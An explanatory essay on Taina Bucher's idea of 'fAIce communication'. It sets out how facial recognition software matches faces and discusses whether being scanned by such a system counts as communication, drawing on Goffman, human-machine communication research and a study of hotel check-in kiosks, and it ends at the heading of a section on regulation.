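# Taina Bucher's "fAIce communication": facial recognition as a form of communication

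## How machines read faces, and what communication scholars mean by a face

The media scholar Taina Bucher coined the term "fAIce communication" for communication between people and machines through the scanned face. The term comes from "Facing AI", Bucher's 2022 article about facial recognition in the journal *Media, Culture & Society*. Natale and Guzman (2022) summarise the argument in *Reclaiming the human in machine cultures*, their introduction to the same journal issue. Scholars have mostly treated the face as part of nonverbal communication among humans, but machines now scan and evaluate faces too, and Bucher argues that this makes people communicate with machines by face. Someone who glances at a phone to unlock it, or walks past a police camera, says nothing and may intend nothing. Whether that person is communicating, and with whom, depends partly on what the software does with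 a face and partly on how broadly "communication" is defined.

### From a picture to a score

Facial recognition is software that compares a measured face with stored faces to establish who someone is. According to the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), work on it began in the mid-1960s, when Woodrow Bledsoe and colleagues at the firm Panoramic Research had people mark landmarks on photographs by hand. A computer then compared 20 distances, such as the width of the mouth. Modern systems consist of a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator, and no longer need hand-marking or a fixed list of distances.

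The detector finds a face in the image and usually rotates, centres and resizes it. Engineers decide what counts as a face at this step. Harvey (2021) points out in *What Is a Face* that the first widely used detector, from 2001, looked for frontal faces in a square of 24 by 24 grey pixels. A later one worked at 80 by 80, and newer ones can find faces less than 20 pixels high. The image sent to the next step is also small, typically between 112 and 256 pixels a side, which is too coarse to show single hairs or pores.

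The feature extractor turns this picture into a list of numbers, called a template. It is a neural network, a program that passes the pixels through many layers of weighted sums, each layer producing a more abstract version of the face than the one before. Developers train the network on labelled photographs of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people. They adjust the weights until pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones.

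Lighting, head position, ageing and facial expression all change the pixels without changing who the person is, so engineers call them "nuisance" variation and train the network to disregard them. This bears directly on Bucher's term because the training treats a smile as irrelevant, though it may be the entire message between two people.

The comparator takes two templates and measures how far apart they lie, treating each as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the template has numbers. One common measure is ordinary straight-line distance:

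$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{(a_1-b_1)^2+(a_2-b_2)^2+\dots+(a_n-b_n)^2}$$

If templates held only two numbers, a stored face at (3, 4) would lie 1 unit from a new picture at (3, 5) and 10 units from one at (9, 12), so the first picture would be the more likely match. Other systems measure the angle between the two points from the origin instead of the distance. The software conventionally reports the result as a similarity score, where a higher number means a closer resemblance.

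Facial recognition software scores how similar two photographs are and reports a match when the score reaches a threshold. It cannot require an exact match, as a password check does, because no two photographs of a face are identical. The system's owner sets the threshold, often on the supplier's advice. The National Academies warn against reading the score as a probability or a "percentage match", because each developer uses its own scale and no standard governs the values. A low score does not prove that two photographs show different people, since a blurred photograph of the right person will also score low.

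### Verification, identification and facial analysis

Engineers use this technology for verification and identification. Verification is a one-to-one check that a person is who they claim to be, such as when a phone compares its user's face with the enrolled owner's. Identification is a one-to-many search for an unknown person among stored faces, such as when police compare a security camera image with a database of custody photographs.

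In *The Work to Make Facial Recognition Work*, a study of hotel guests checking in by face, Greiffenhagen, Xu and Reeves (2022) observe that verification tends to be overt and to need some cooperation, whereas identification is often non-voluntary and hidden from the people being identified. But an employer or an examination board can make verification compulsory, and police can announce that they are scanning a street.

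Facial analysis is often called facial recognition, but it is a different technology. It infers a trait or a state, such as age, gender or emotion, from a single image. The National Academies stress that recognition always compares two images and uses "entirely different machinery" to do so. The US standards institute, NIST, also tests identity software and image analysis in separate programmes under its *Face Technology Evaluations*. "Gender Shades", a well-known 2018 study, found that commercial software misclassified the gender of dark-skinned women far more often than that of other groups. People still cite it in public debate as a test of facial recognition, although the software it tested inferred gender and could not identify anyone.

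Greiffenhagen and colleagues concede that the distinction is a practical one, since recognising a person is also, in a loose sense, analysing a face. But it matters for any claim about communication, because an argument that fits one use may fail for the other. Software that estimates a person's mood treats the face as a sign of something inside them, which is close to how people treat each other's faces, while software that checks a passport photograph uses the face as an index to a record.

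### Thresholds and errors

Facial recognition software can wrongly match pictures of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two pictures of the same person (a missed match). How often false matches occur depends heavily on how many comparisons a task requires.

Consider a hypothetical system that wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of strangers it compares. In verification, it makes a single comparison, so an impostor has a one in 100,000 chance of getting through. In identification, it compares the unknown face with every face in the database. If the database holds a million faces and the person is not among them, the expected number of false matches is 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, where *f* is the false match rate and *N* is the number of stored faces.

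| Stored faces | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (verification) | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | about 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

The software is the same in every row. For only one in a hundred searches of the million faces to produce a false match, its owner would need a false match rate of about one in 100 million per comparison, a thousand times stricter than the rate used in these rows.

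Police systems do run at rates of roughly that order. In official tests reported by Computer Weekly, software from the Japanese firm NEC falsely matched one person in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000 faces, at a threshold of 0.6. Each person is compared with all 10,000 faces, so the rate is about one false match in 60 million comparisons. Results on the street have been better. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, London's Metropolitan Police received 2,077 alerts from live cameras in 2024–25, of which ten were false, a false positive rate of 0.0003%.

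Owners obtain low false-match rates by raising the threshold, but this also makes the software miss more true matches. The UK National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) documents this trade-off in the Cognitec software that searches the country's Police National Database. The testers ran pictures of about 400 volunteers against some 180,000 stored images. With no threshold, the correct face came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches where the person was in the database, or 99.91%. With a threshold of 0.9, that share fell to 91.9%, so roughly 285 searches missed a person who was in the database, but searches for people who were not in it returned nobody. At 0.8, 1.5% of such searches for men and 3.8% of those for women returned a stranger. (NEC's 0.6 can't be compared with Cognitec's 0.8, because the two firms' scales are unrelated.) Most of the test photographs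 were of good quality, and blurred or badly lit pictures would push more true matches below any given threshold.

Investigators often prefer to have no threshold, which is understandable because they want leads. The software then returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, whether or not the right person is in the database, and an officer looks through them. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that a higher threshold on the national database cut the share of searches yielding a potential match from 56% to 14%, and that police chiefs reversed the change the next month after forces complained. So whether two pictures count as "a match" depends on somebody's earlier decision about which mistakes they would rather risk.

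A larger database needs a higher threshold, but usually only a little higher, because the best score among strangers rises slowly as the database grows. Similarly, the tallest person in a group of 10,000 is only somewhat taller than the tallest in a group of 1,000. Identical twins are an exception. The National Academies report that current software cannot tell them apart, and a threshold high enough to exclude them would also exclude a great many true matches.

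### Goffman's face

For the sociologist Erving Goffman, who studied how people behave in one another's company, a person's face is social rather than physical. His 1955 essay "On Face-Work", reprinted in *Interaction Ritual* (Goffman, 1967), begins with the idea of a "line", the pattern of words and gestures by which a person in an encounter expresses a view of the situation and of everyone in it, including themselves. Face is "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through the line that others take him to be following. A lecturer who speaks with assurance, for example, claims the standing of someone who knows the subject. An elementary mistake on the blackboard puts that claim in doubt, and the lecturer may blush, falter or make a joke of it.

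Goffman writes that face in this sense is "not lodged in or on his body". It lies in the flow of the encounter and becomes apparent only when the participants interpret what is happening. It also depends on other people, who can withdraw their support when someone's conduct no longer fits the face they claim.

Facework is what people do to keep their conduct consistent with their own face and that of others. Much of it is avoidance, such as steering away from awkward topics or pretending not to notice a stranger stumble. When an incident is too obvious to ignore, people repair it, and Goffman divides the repair into four moves. Someone draws attention to the offence, the offender apologises or gives an excuse, the others accept it, and the offender thanks them. "Excuse me" followed by "Certainly" is a short version of this exchange.

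Goffman does not require intention. People take a line whether they mean to or not, because others will read one into their behaviour, and he counts glances and gestures as part of an encounter "whether intended or not". A commuter who passes a camera without trying to convey anything is therefore not excluded on that ground alone. But facework is also mutual. It requires people to notice how others are interpreting them and relies on each participant's concern for the others' feelings. A comparator has no standing of its own to lose and cannot tactfully overlook a stumble.

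Natale and Guzman use "algorithmic facework" for the process by which, in Bucher's account, people communicate with machines through their faces. The phrase applies Goffman's word to the anatomical face, although his definition had separated the two.

### Machines as partners in communication

Bucher's term also needs an idea from human-machine communication, a research field that treats machines as partners in communication as well as channels for it. Older media theory saw technology only as a channel. Paper, radio, television and the Web shaped messages, but, as Natale and Guzman put it, humans produced and interpreted them. For Richards, Spence and Edwards, treating machines as partners is the crucial difference between this field and the study of computer-mediated communication. A person who asks a voice assistant for the weather is communicating with a machine, rather than through one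 as two friends do on a video call.

Much of the field concerns how people respond to such devices. Guzman and Lewis's research agenda in *Artificial Intelligence and Communication* (2019) covers how people make sense of a device as a communicator, how they relate to it and, in turn, to themselves and others, and how this affects the boundary between human and machine. Others, such as Banks and de Graaf in *Toward an Agent-Agnostic Transmission Model*, start from the roles in the exchange. They object to reserving sender and receiver for humans and propose assigning these roles by function. By that standard, an airport gate could be a receiver when it takes in a face and compares it with a passport photograph, and a sender when it opens.

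Natale and Guzman write that AI technology itself forms and interprets messages. A comparator with a threshold interprets faces if interpreting means producing an output that depends systematically on the input, but not if it means understanding what someone is trying to say. But Natale and Guzman also hold that the agency of machines emerges only in relation to humans and their cultures, and they criticise recent scholarship for fixating on the machine almost to the exclusion of people.

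Their standard examples, such as Amazon's Alexa and software that writes news, produce language, so it is natural to speak of messages, but facial recognition mostly does not produce language. *The Messages of Mute Machines*, an essay on factory equipment, argues that industrial machines communicate too, because industrial processes could not run without an exchange of information between worker and machine. On that view, a scanner can communicate without producing language. But this notion of communication is very wide, and would seem to include any machine with a lever and a gauge.

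## Bucher's argument that a scanned face communicates

Bucher starts from the premise that the face is a socially constructed medium of communication. This account relies on Natale and Guzman's summary of her article and on sentences other researchers have quoted from it.

"Socially constructed" here means that a face gets its meaning from shared habits of reading faces, not from anatomy alone. A raised eyebrow, for example, signals scepticism by convention, even though people everywhere use the same muscles to raise it. Algorithmic systems now scan and judge faces too, so, Bucher writes, "faces are no longer (if they ever were) meaningful only for humans". According to the editors, she concludes that people now engage in a type of human-machine communication by face, which takes place within hierarchies of human power.

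The capitals in "fAIce" spell AI inside the word "face." In her subtitle, Bucher calls fAIce communication the "modus operandi" of facial recognition systems, which makes communication by face the way they work, not just a side effect.

Much depends on whether "meaningful for" has a weak sense, in which a machine's response depends on the face, or a strong one that requires understanding. A phone that unlocks for its owner meets only the weak sense. But if the meaning of a face depends on who reads it and by what conventions, as the premise about social construction holds, a new kind of reader can change what people do with their faces even if it lacks understanding. For example, passport offices ask for a blank expression that may look unfriendly at a dinner party, and travellers learn to produce it.

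The editors do not say which hierarchies of power Bucher has in mind, but an obvious candidate is the inequality between a system's owner and the people it scans. Even when software delivers the result, the owner chooses the threshold, whose photographs go into the database and what happens after a match. The person in front of the camera usually sees neither the score nor the threshold.

### State control and everyday life

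Bucher argues that consumer technology shows how far facial recognition has become "an integral part of our everyday lives", though many people think of it as an instrument of the state. Xu and Greiffenhagen (2024) quote this remark in *The disciplined customer* to introduce their study of hotel guests who check in by face, and they point out that most research has dealt with identification and surveillance instead of verification.

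Figures collected from other studies support Bucher, at least for China. The payment company Alipay introduced "smile to pay" in 2017. By 2019, more than 1,000 convenience stores had devices for paying by face, and in 2021 more than 495 million people in China used the technology to pay. China also had 170 million surveillance cameras in use in 2018, so the convenient uses of the technology have grown alongside the state's uses.

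Public attitudes are mixed. In surveys that Xu and Greiffenhagen cite from China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, people mainly associated facial recognition with convenience and security, and approval was highest in China. But Greiffenhagen and colleagues mention other research in which Chinese residents strongly rejected it. A theory of communication needs to account for both people who willingly offer their faces to a phone many times a day and people whom a police camera picks out without their knowledge.

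### The human in "machine cultures"

Bucher's article opened a themed issue called "Reclaiming the Human in Machine Cultures". "Machine culture" refers to the idea that machines, as well as humans, produce culture. Natale and Guzman criticise a fixation on machines, which they explain as an over-correction after years in which scholars paid technology too little attention. They see popular talk of technology as the driver of progress as part of the same problem. They propose drawing on media and cultural studies, where scholars have long studied how people make meaning with newspapers, film and television. In her announcement of the issue, *New Themed Issue of Media, Culture & Society*, Guzman wrote that the contributors help "reaffirm the centrality of the human".

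Bucher's opening article claims that faces have meaning beyond humans, which is largely compatible with the issue's focus on people because the editors hold that meaning arises where humans and technology meet, not from the machine's functions or people's actions alone. On this view, a machine can read faces while people remain responsible for how it reads them. In the same issue, Nanna Bonde Thylstrup similarly argues that datasets remain sites of human power, even though people build them by, through and for machines.

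The editors also ask which humans scholars should reclaim. They write that computer scientists often worked with a very restricted image of the user, typically a white, middle-class man, whereas diverse communities encounter real technologies. They also want theory from outside the West to shape the field. These points are a reason to be cautious about saying that "people" in general communicate with machines by face. The British police software made more false matches for women than for men, and a wrong result harms a suspect much more than a hotel guest.

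### Links with Bucher's earlier work

Bucher wrote about algorithms, and especially about Facebook, for years before she published on faces. Her earlier ideas help make sense of fAIce communication, but the connections drawn here are an interpretation, and the editors do not report that she makes them.

One of these ideas is the algorithmic imaginary, which Bucher (2016) defines as "the way in which people imagine, perceive and experience algorithms", together with what such imaginings make possible. For nine months she searched Twitter for remarks about Facebook's algorithm. She contacted 47 people who had made them, and 25 agreed to answer questions by email. One was Kayla, a 23-year-old student who had posted about being broke and single and had looked at nursery decorations for a baby shower gift. Facebook then suggested dating apps and pregnancy apps side by side. Kayla could not see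 the code, but she had a strong sense of how it had classified her. Bucher asks how far people come to see themselves "through the 'eyes' of the algorithm".

Everyone in the study had already noticed the algorithm and tweeted about it, so the study can't show how common such experiences are, but it does show that people form ideas about systems they cannot inspect. Some of the hotel guests whom Xu and Greiffenhagen filmed took off glasses, hats or masks for the face scan, apparently because they too had an idea of what it required.

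Bucher told the website DigiLabour in an interview that what users do on a platform feeds back into the system, so their beliefs about an algorithm, true or false, help to shape it. The parallel is weaker here too, because a guest who removes a hat changes the picture but not normally the network that compares it. A pedestrian who does not know about a camera has no beliefs about it to act on, except perhaps a general suspicion that cameras are around. The algorithmic imaginary therefore fits phones and check-in kiosks better than hidden identification.

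Bucher's account of power is a closer match. In *If... Then*, Bucher (2018) follows the philosopher Michel Foucault in treating power as something that people exercise in relationships and that produces ways of acting and knowing. She therefore declines to argue that algorithms simply "have power". Power also works through the claims people make about algorithms, so a study of the code alone would miss much of it. She defines the politics of algorithms as their part in "world-making", the ordering of different ways of being in the world. In the interview, she said that the most powerful thing about these systems is how they "govern the possible field of action of others".

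At an airport gate, for example, the score matters only because a border agency has connected it to a barrier and the traveller has few other ways through. This helps explain the editors' phrase "hierarchies of human power."

Bucher's work on Facebook also describes what people must do before an algorithm can process them. New members fill in a profile with fixed categories because the software could not compare free descriptions. A face template makes faces comparable in a similar way, but people can be scanned without knowing it, unlike Facebook members filling in a form.

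Bucher's idea of ambivalence concerns how to criticise technology. The University of Oslo lists a 2019 article by her on "the promise of ambivalence", and she explained the idea to DigiLabour. Journalists kept asking her whether algorithms were good or bad or, more often, how bad they were, and she came to distrust criticism on demand. By ambivalence she means holding on to "both/and" where others want "either/or", even if the tension never resolves, which she distinguishes from indecision. She also means looking for stories that people overlook because they lack a hero or a villain.

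Her remark about state control and everyday life has this both/and form, but one sentence is too little evidence to infer much more. We can't tell from ambivalence as a method whether she would permit or ban any given use of facial recognition.

### Gates and Celis Bueno on the politics of the face

Other scholars have made separate criticisms of machine vision that overlap with Bucher's. In *Our Biometric Future* (2011), a history of facial recognition, Kelly Gates argues that beliefs about what the technology could do shaped its development as much as what it could actually do, according to Santo's summary in *Facing Identity* (2024). The US Department of Defense paid for much of the early research, which steered it towards national security. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, supporters promoted facial recognition as a way to find terrorists. Gates describes the target as a "face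 of terror", an imagined face made up of stereotypes about people from the Middle East and parts of Asia.

The publisher describes Gates's book as a study of a "failed technocratic approach to governance", in which new technologies serve as short-sighted solutions to complex social problems. The book came out before neural networks made facial recognition software accurate, so "failed" no longer describes how well the software matches faces. But the objection was also about solving social problems with technology, and software that reliably finds a wanted person may still do little about the conditions that produced the crime.

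Gates also calls the face an "index to identity" and says that biometric technologies "bind identity to the body". On this description, a face connects a body to a name, much like a fingerprint. This is a less social view of the face than Bucher's, and it is closer to what the engineers built for verification and identification.

Celis Bueno (2020), in *The Face Revisited*, starts from "faciality", the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari's term for the social process that makes a head into a face others can read and classify. In a passage that Santo quotes, Celis Bueno concludes that the face is not a "universal or natural given" but the product of "a specific social assemblage", a particular arrangement of people, institutions and techniques. Bucher's premise, as the editors report it, is similar, but she uses it to explain communication instead of Celis Bueno's subject, power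 over individuals.

Celis Bueno argues that facial recognition combines two contradictory forms of power. Modern institutions such as schools and prisons treated people as individuals, and the face was the sign of individuality. Newer forms of power work statistically, on data drawn from whole populations, and depend less on the individual. Deleuze and Guattari call the first form "social subjection", which treats someone as a person with an identity and a role, and the second "machinic enslavement", in which people function as parts of a larger machine. At a passport gate, for instance, a traveller is both a named citizen with a right to enter and a template to be compared.

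The idea that the face is a social product is more plausible when applied to what people take a face to signify, such as race, respectability or danger. The physical differences between faces are real, since without them the software behind the British police database could not find the right person as reliably as it does.

### The charge of physiognomy

Physiognomy is the old belief that facial features reveal a person's character. In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson (2022) argue that AI has given this pseudoscience a "digital renaissance", and that lawmakers should treat physiognomic AI as unfair and deceptive in itself. Their definition of it, which Santo quotes, covers software that infers or ranks things like people's character, capabilities and future prospects from their physical or behavioural characteristics.

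Wu and Zhang claimed that their software could tell criminals from other people by face with 89.51% accuracy. Kosinski and Wang reported up to 91% accuracy in telling gay people from straight people. Santo objects that a program that labelled everyone straight would be right 93% of the time. That comparison is fair only if the test photographs contained gay and straight people in the same proportions as the population. A better objection is that neither result shows a causal link between facial anatomy and the trait, because the photographs also differ in many other ways.

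Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* describes an experiment in which participants guessed people's social class from dating-site pictures and were right about 57% of the time. With photographs taken under standardised conditions, they were right 51.5% of the time, close to chance. This suggests that much of the signal comes from how people present themselves in a picture, though software might detect cues in faces that people miss. Someone choosing a dating photograph is trying to make an impression on others, so a program trained on such pictures may be detecting communication between humans rather than biology.

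Giggle, a social media app for women, required a selfie for what the company called "bio-metric gender verification". Despite the name, the software performed facial analysis. According to Santo, the check shut out many women, including many trans women. Scheuerman and colleagues tested gender classifiers from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on 2,450 photographs and found that different services often labelled the same picture differently. All four could label people only as male or female.

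Emotion software makes a similar leap when it infers a feeling from a measured facial movement. *The Body-Algorithm-Emotion Loop* (2026), an account of an art installation, breaks the process into layers. A scheme of six supposedly universal emotions supplies the categories, a coding system describes muscle movements such as a raised cheek or a pulled lip corner, and a trained model turns these movements into an emotion label with a confidence score. The installation makes the inference visible but does not measure how often it is wrong.

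These objections apply most directly to facial analysis. Kember (2014) makes a related objection to face recognition, arguing that its algorithms build in discriminatory ways of seeing that treat classes of faces as fixed. Santo also objects to the idea that facial features encode "identities", but that word can refer either to a category such as race or gender or to being a particular named individual. A comparator can match two photographs of the same woman without assigning her to any category, although its errors may still affect some groups more than others.

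The editors' statement that algorithmic systems scan and judge faces could cover both technologies. Bucher's title refers to facial recognition, and her argument, as the editors report it, does not depend on machines being able to read anyone's character.

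## Is a face scan really communication?

The most detailed evidence comes from hotel lobbies in China, where Xu and Greiffenhagen filmed guests checking in at a kiosk that gave spoken instructions and scanned their faces. This is a favourable case for Bucher because the guests knew about the scan, wanted it to work and had to respond with their faces.

### Checking in by face

The researchers worked in two self-service hotels of the same chain and recorded 674 check-ins over 15 months. On two days the kiosk was out of order and staff checked in all 51 guests, which left 623 who approached it. Of these, 13 could not complete the process, mostly because the kiosk could not find their booking, so the figures for the scan cover 610 guests.

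A guest first placed an ID card on a sensor. The kiosk then showed the camera picture with a frame for the face, and a recorded voice gave six instructions: close your eyes, open your eyes, shake your head, stay still, open your mouth, close your mouth. The instructions were for liveness detection, which checks that a living person is at the camera. Without this check, someone could hold up a good photograph of the right person, and it might match the stored face.

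The check could succeed at any point, and one guest passed after three instructions. If it didn't succeed, the kiosk went through the six instructions up to three times, then announced that recognition had failed and the guest had to start again.

| When recognition succeeded | Guests | Share | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First cycle of instructions | 102 | 17% | 17% |
| Second cycle | 228 | 37% | 54% |
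| Third cycle | 194 | 32% | 86% |
| After at least one error message | 86 | 14% | 100% |

83% of guests needed more than one cycle. Many took a repeated instruction as a sign that they had done something wrong, as pupils do when a teacher repeats a question. One man turned his head only to the left in the first cycle, then turned it both ways, twice, in the second. Another at first closed his eyes for only 0.3 seconds and opened them before the voice asked him to. The next time, he kept them shut for 1.2 seconds and waited for the instruction. Many guests also began to wait, because they had learned that the instructions came in pairs.

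It is less clear that the new movements helped. The kiosk didn't show which movement it had failed to detect, and some guests might have succeeded by repeating exactly what they had done before.

A few guests swore at the kiosk, and one called it an idiot. More often, guests smiled or laughed at themselves, typically when someone they knew was watching. Xu and Greiffenhagen conclude that these guests felt they were losing face in front of others. This is facework in Goffman's original sense, since by laughing, a guest shows a companion that they also find it silly to perform for the camera. But the laugh was directed at the companion, and nothing suggests that it affected the kiosk.

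### The case for communication

Banks and de Graaf offer the best theoretical support for Bucher's term. They define meaning-making as a process in which a system responds to a signal in its surroundings, extracts information and assigns it some value. A machine need not do this the way a human would. To judge whether something can fill a role in communication, they suggest looking for agency (the capacity to make a difference by acting), interactivity (exchanges that each depend on the one before) and influence (an actual effect on the other party).

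The kiosk has all three to some degree. Its output decides whether a guest receives the password to a room, and it plainly influenced how people shook their heads. Its interactivity is more limited, because what the voice said next depended only on whether the check had succeeded yet. The guests contributed much more to the exchange, since they listened, guessed what had gone wrong and tried something else.

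Banks and de Graaf deliberately leave open how much interactivity communication requires, and their own examples require very little. When a player presses a button on a game controller and it vibrates, they treat the vibration as a message, comparable to the "ouch" of someone who has just been pushed. They expect readers to object that this is mere reaction, and they reply that the objection relies on a human standard. That may be so, but a definition that includes game controllers does little to explain what is special about scanning a face.

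The guests' behaviour supports Bucher's case better than the definition does. They treated the voice as giving instructions and the repetition as a judgment of their answers, and they revised their facial movements in response, which people rarely do for a controller.

However, this exchange took place in the liveness check, whereas the software that matches faces treats expression as noise. A phone that unlocks at a glance gives its owner no instructions, and unlocking it is much less like a conversation. The hotel study therefore supports the idea of communication by face more strongly than the idea that facial recognition itself is communication.

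### Signals and signs

Schiller (2025), in *The Janusian Face of Facial Recognition, Part 1*, argues that humans interpret signs while computers only process signals. Schiller does not mention Bucher, so this is an independent argument.

It relies on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, for whom a sign involves a relation between three things: the sign, the object it stands for, and the "interpretant", which is the effect the sign has on whoever interprets it. In the case of a passport photograph, the picture is the sign, the traveller is the object, and the border officer's thought that this is the same woman is the interpretant. Cause and effect need only two things, such as a switch and a lamp. Peirce allowed that machines work like minds in some respects, but he distinguished a genuine three-part relation from a collection of two-part ones. Schiller treats facial recognition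 as such a collection and concludes that the person and the software "are not equals in this relation".

On this account, the kiosk's template stands for the guest only from the hotel's point of view. Inside the kiosk, one set of numbers leads to another and eventually to a password. Schiller takes a test from the philosopher James Fetzer, who points out that something can affect a system's behaviour without being a sign for that system. Warm air makes a thermostat switch off, for example, but it would be odd to say the air stands for anything to the thermostat.

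One possible reply is that facial recognition can be wrong about who someone is, and it seems that only something that represents the world can be wrong about it. But a thermostat with a broken sensor can also be "wrong", and in both cases the standard of correctness comes from what people wanted the device to do. Schiller cites the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela for the similar view that a machine's purpose is not a property of the machine itself. This seems right for a comparator, but it does not rule out a machine that could interpret a sign.

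Schiller also reports a more generous view from Frieder Nake, a computer scientist and artist. Nake describes an "algorithmic sign" with two interpretants, one produced by a human and the other by a computer, and calls both acts interpretation. Yet he denies that interaction between people and computers is truly reciprocal. So someone can accept that a machine interprets a face and still doubt that the machine and the person are communicating with each other.

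Another account in the same essay may be a greater threat to Bucher's term. Clarisse Sieckenius de Souza, who studies interfaces as messages, treats the computer as a channel through which designers send users a "one-shot message" about how to operate it. The kiosk fits this description well, since somebody chose the words "please open your mouth" before any guest arrived. Guests would then be communicating with the hotel and its suppliers through a machine, which is the older model that human-machine communication was meant to go beyond. But this model explains only half of the exchange, the designers' message to the guest. When the guest responds by opening their mouth, the software processes the response and, in most cases, no designer sees it.

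### People, texts and institutions

A face scan also involves more than one person and one device. In *Surveillance at the (inter)face*, Jones (2024) argues that an interface is the whole occasion on which equipment, texts, social relationships and habits come together. Jones does not discuss Bucher either.

Police in the Chinese city of Xiangyang installed facial recognition cameras at a street crossing, along with a large screen that displayed jaywalkers' faces, names and identity numbers. According to a New York Times report that Jones quotes, people were at first excited to see themselves on the screen, until official media told them it was a punishment. This changed the meaning of the display without any change to the equipment.

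Jones mainly studies PimEyes, a website where anyone can upload a picture of a face to search for other pictures of it online. The company presents this as a way for people to protect their privacy. A free search returns small images without usable web addresses, and users must pay to find out where the pictures are. Subscriptions ran from $29.99 to $299.99 a month at the time of the study. Jones examined the website, 23 news stories, 20 TikTok videos and 25 Reddit posts with their comments. The sample is small, so it can show how people respond to the service but not how common each response is.

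One Reddit user found a face on pornographic sites that looked "too much like me" and paid to make sure it was somebody else. The software had found a resemblance between two pictures. The user was alarmed because they knew how other people might treat that resemblance, and because the website charged for the answer. Jones's approach explains this reaction better than a model with one sender and one receiver.

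The hotel check-ins also involved more people than the kiosk's design suggests. Greiffenhagen and colleagues, whose recordings overlap with those of the hotel study, describe companions who stepped out of the camera's view or reminded a guest to take off their glasses. A staff member helped in about 70 of the 361 successful check-ins they counted.

This broader view fits Natale and Guzman's emphasis on people, but it does not settle Bucher's question. If posters, companions and newspapers are all part of the interface, people are certainly communicating, but perhaps only with one another.

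### Does communication require understanding?

If it does, the kiosk does not communicate. Xu and Greiffenhagen recall Lucy Suchman's study of people struggling with a photocopier, which found that the machine registered only the few user actions that changed its state. A human observer could see much more of what the users were trying to do. The kiosk was similarly limited, whereas a hotel clerk would have noticed that a guest was embarrassed, or was fed up and wanted to go to bed.

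But understanding on one side may be enough for Bucher's argument. The guests understood the instructions and answered with their faces. It fails only if "communication" requires two parties to share a meaning, and nothing in the editors' summary indicates that she claims this.

Experiments can't settle how to define "communication", but they could show how much a given machine responds to. Researchers could compare a guest who closes their eyes when asked with one who happens to blink at that moment. If the kiosk accepts both, it is detecting a movement rather than an answer. Researchers could also test how a system handles mistakes, since a kiosk that said "you opened your eyes too early" would respond to what the guest had done in a way that repeating the instruction does not. Interviews would help show how guests understood a repeated instruction, which the hotel study mostly infers from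 their movements.

### Does communication require equality?

Xu and Greiffenhagen end by warning that the phrase "human-machine communication" may suggest two equal "partners" who adapt to each other, when in some situations only the human adapts. They cite Bucher only for her remark about everyday uses of facial recognition, so they are not directing the warning at her argument. The warning would not refute her argument anyway, because unequal parties can still communicate, as a sergeant and recruits do during a drill. Bucher's account, as Natale and Guzman report it, already places communication by face within hierarchies of human power.

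More seriously, the kiosk did not adjust. When a person fails to follow an instruction, whoever gave it usually rephrases it or demonstrates what they want. The kiosk repeated the same words, which left the guest to work out what the software needed. Xu and Greiffenhagen call the guest's effort a "technomorphic" move, in which people try to think like the machine instead of treating it as human.

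Their term "disciplined customer" puts the machine in command, whereas the editors' phrase refers to power among humans. The recordings fit the editors' phrase quite well. When a guest approached a staff member first, which was rare, the staff member sent them to use the kiosk themselves. Guests could avoid the scan only if something broke. The kiosk had authority over guests because the hotel had given it control of the room passwords.

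To help separate these explanations, a hotel could have a clerk read out the same six instructions in the same order while a camera ran the check. If guests laughed and swore just as much, their discomfort would come more from the rigid script than from dealing with a machine. It would also be useful to know whether the hotel or its supplier changed the instructions after many guests had failed the check. That would be a form of adjustment, though a slow one made by humans, and too late for the guest who was stuck.

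### Can people communicate without knowing it?

Hidden identification is the hardest case for Bucher's view. Greiffenhagen and colleagues observe that surveillance systems are purposely designed to exclude interaction with the people they recognise. A hotel guest who has trouble with a face scan can take off a hat and try again, but someone arrested because of a hidden false match had no chance to correct it at the time. Such a scan also does poorly on Banks and de Graaf's test of interactivity, because the person gets no response until an officer stops them, and the exchange is then between two people.

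People convey a great deal without meaning to. Gramigna and Voto (2022), in *Notes on the semiotics of face recognition*, write that faces display identity, age, emotions and much else "either willingly or unwillingly". But they are describing how people perceive one another when they interact socially, and Goffman's unintended glances also occur in encounters. Someone who blushes at a dinner party doesn't intend to, but knows that others are present and can respond. A detective who secretly watches a suspect from a parked car may learn a lot from the suspect's face, yet few people would say that the two had communicated.

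With PimEyes, the person in the picture does not have to be present. Nine of the 25 Reddit posts that Jones collected mentioned using the site to find images of other people, and six of the 20 TikTok videos advised viewers on doing so. PimEyes says it does not allow this, but according to Dublin Inquirer's *As government moves to give Gardaí facial-recognition tech, it’s already available*, it has no mechanism to prevent it. The search is about the stranger in the photograph, as gossip is about an absent friend. The photograph may once have been a message to that person's friends, but the search is not part of that exchange.

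The phrase "modus operandi" in Bucher's subtitle suggests that "fAIce communication" covers all facial recognition systems. But if people who do not know they are being scanned are not communicating, the term describes only some of these systems, unless she adopts a definition of communication as broad as the one that includes game controllers.

People who know that cameras are common may manage their faces in public even when they can't tell whether a particular camera is scanning them. Jones draws on Foucault's account of the panopticon, a prison in which inmates behave as if someone were watching because they can't tell whether anyone is. If passers-by do the same, they are at least responding to facial recognition in general. Researchers could test this by observing the same street with and without signs announcing live facial recognition, recording how many people cover their faces or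 take another route, and asking a sample whether they noticed the signs. A clear change in behaviour would support extending Bucher's term to openly announced police cameras. If hardly anyone noticed the signs, the term would fit very few of the people scanned.

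## What the argument means for rules on facial recognition

Bucher is not known to have proposed any policy on facial recognition, so any link between her argument and the law is an inference. Lawmakers and campaigners mostly favour making the software more accurate and fair, allowing some uses under strict conditions, or banning some or all uses. The European Union's AI Act combines all three approaches, though each rests on a different view of what is wrong: the errors, the lack of control over the people who run the cameras, or the scanning itself.

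### Making the software more accurate and fair

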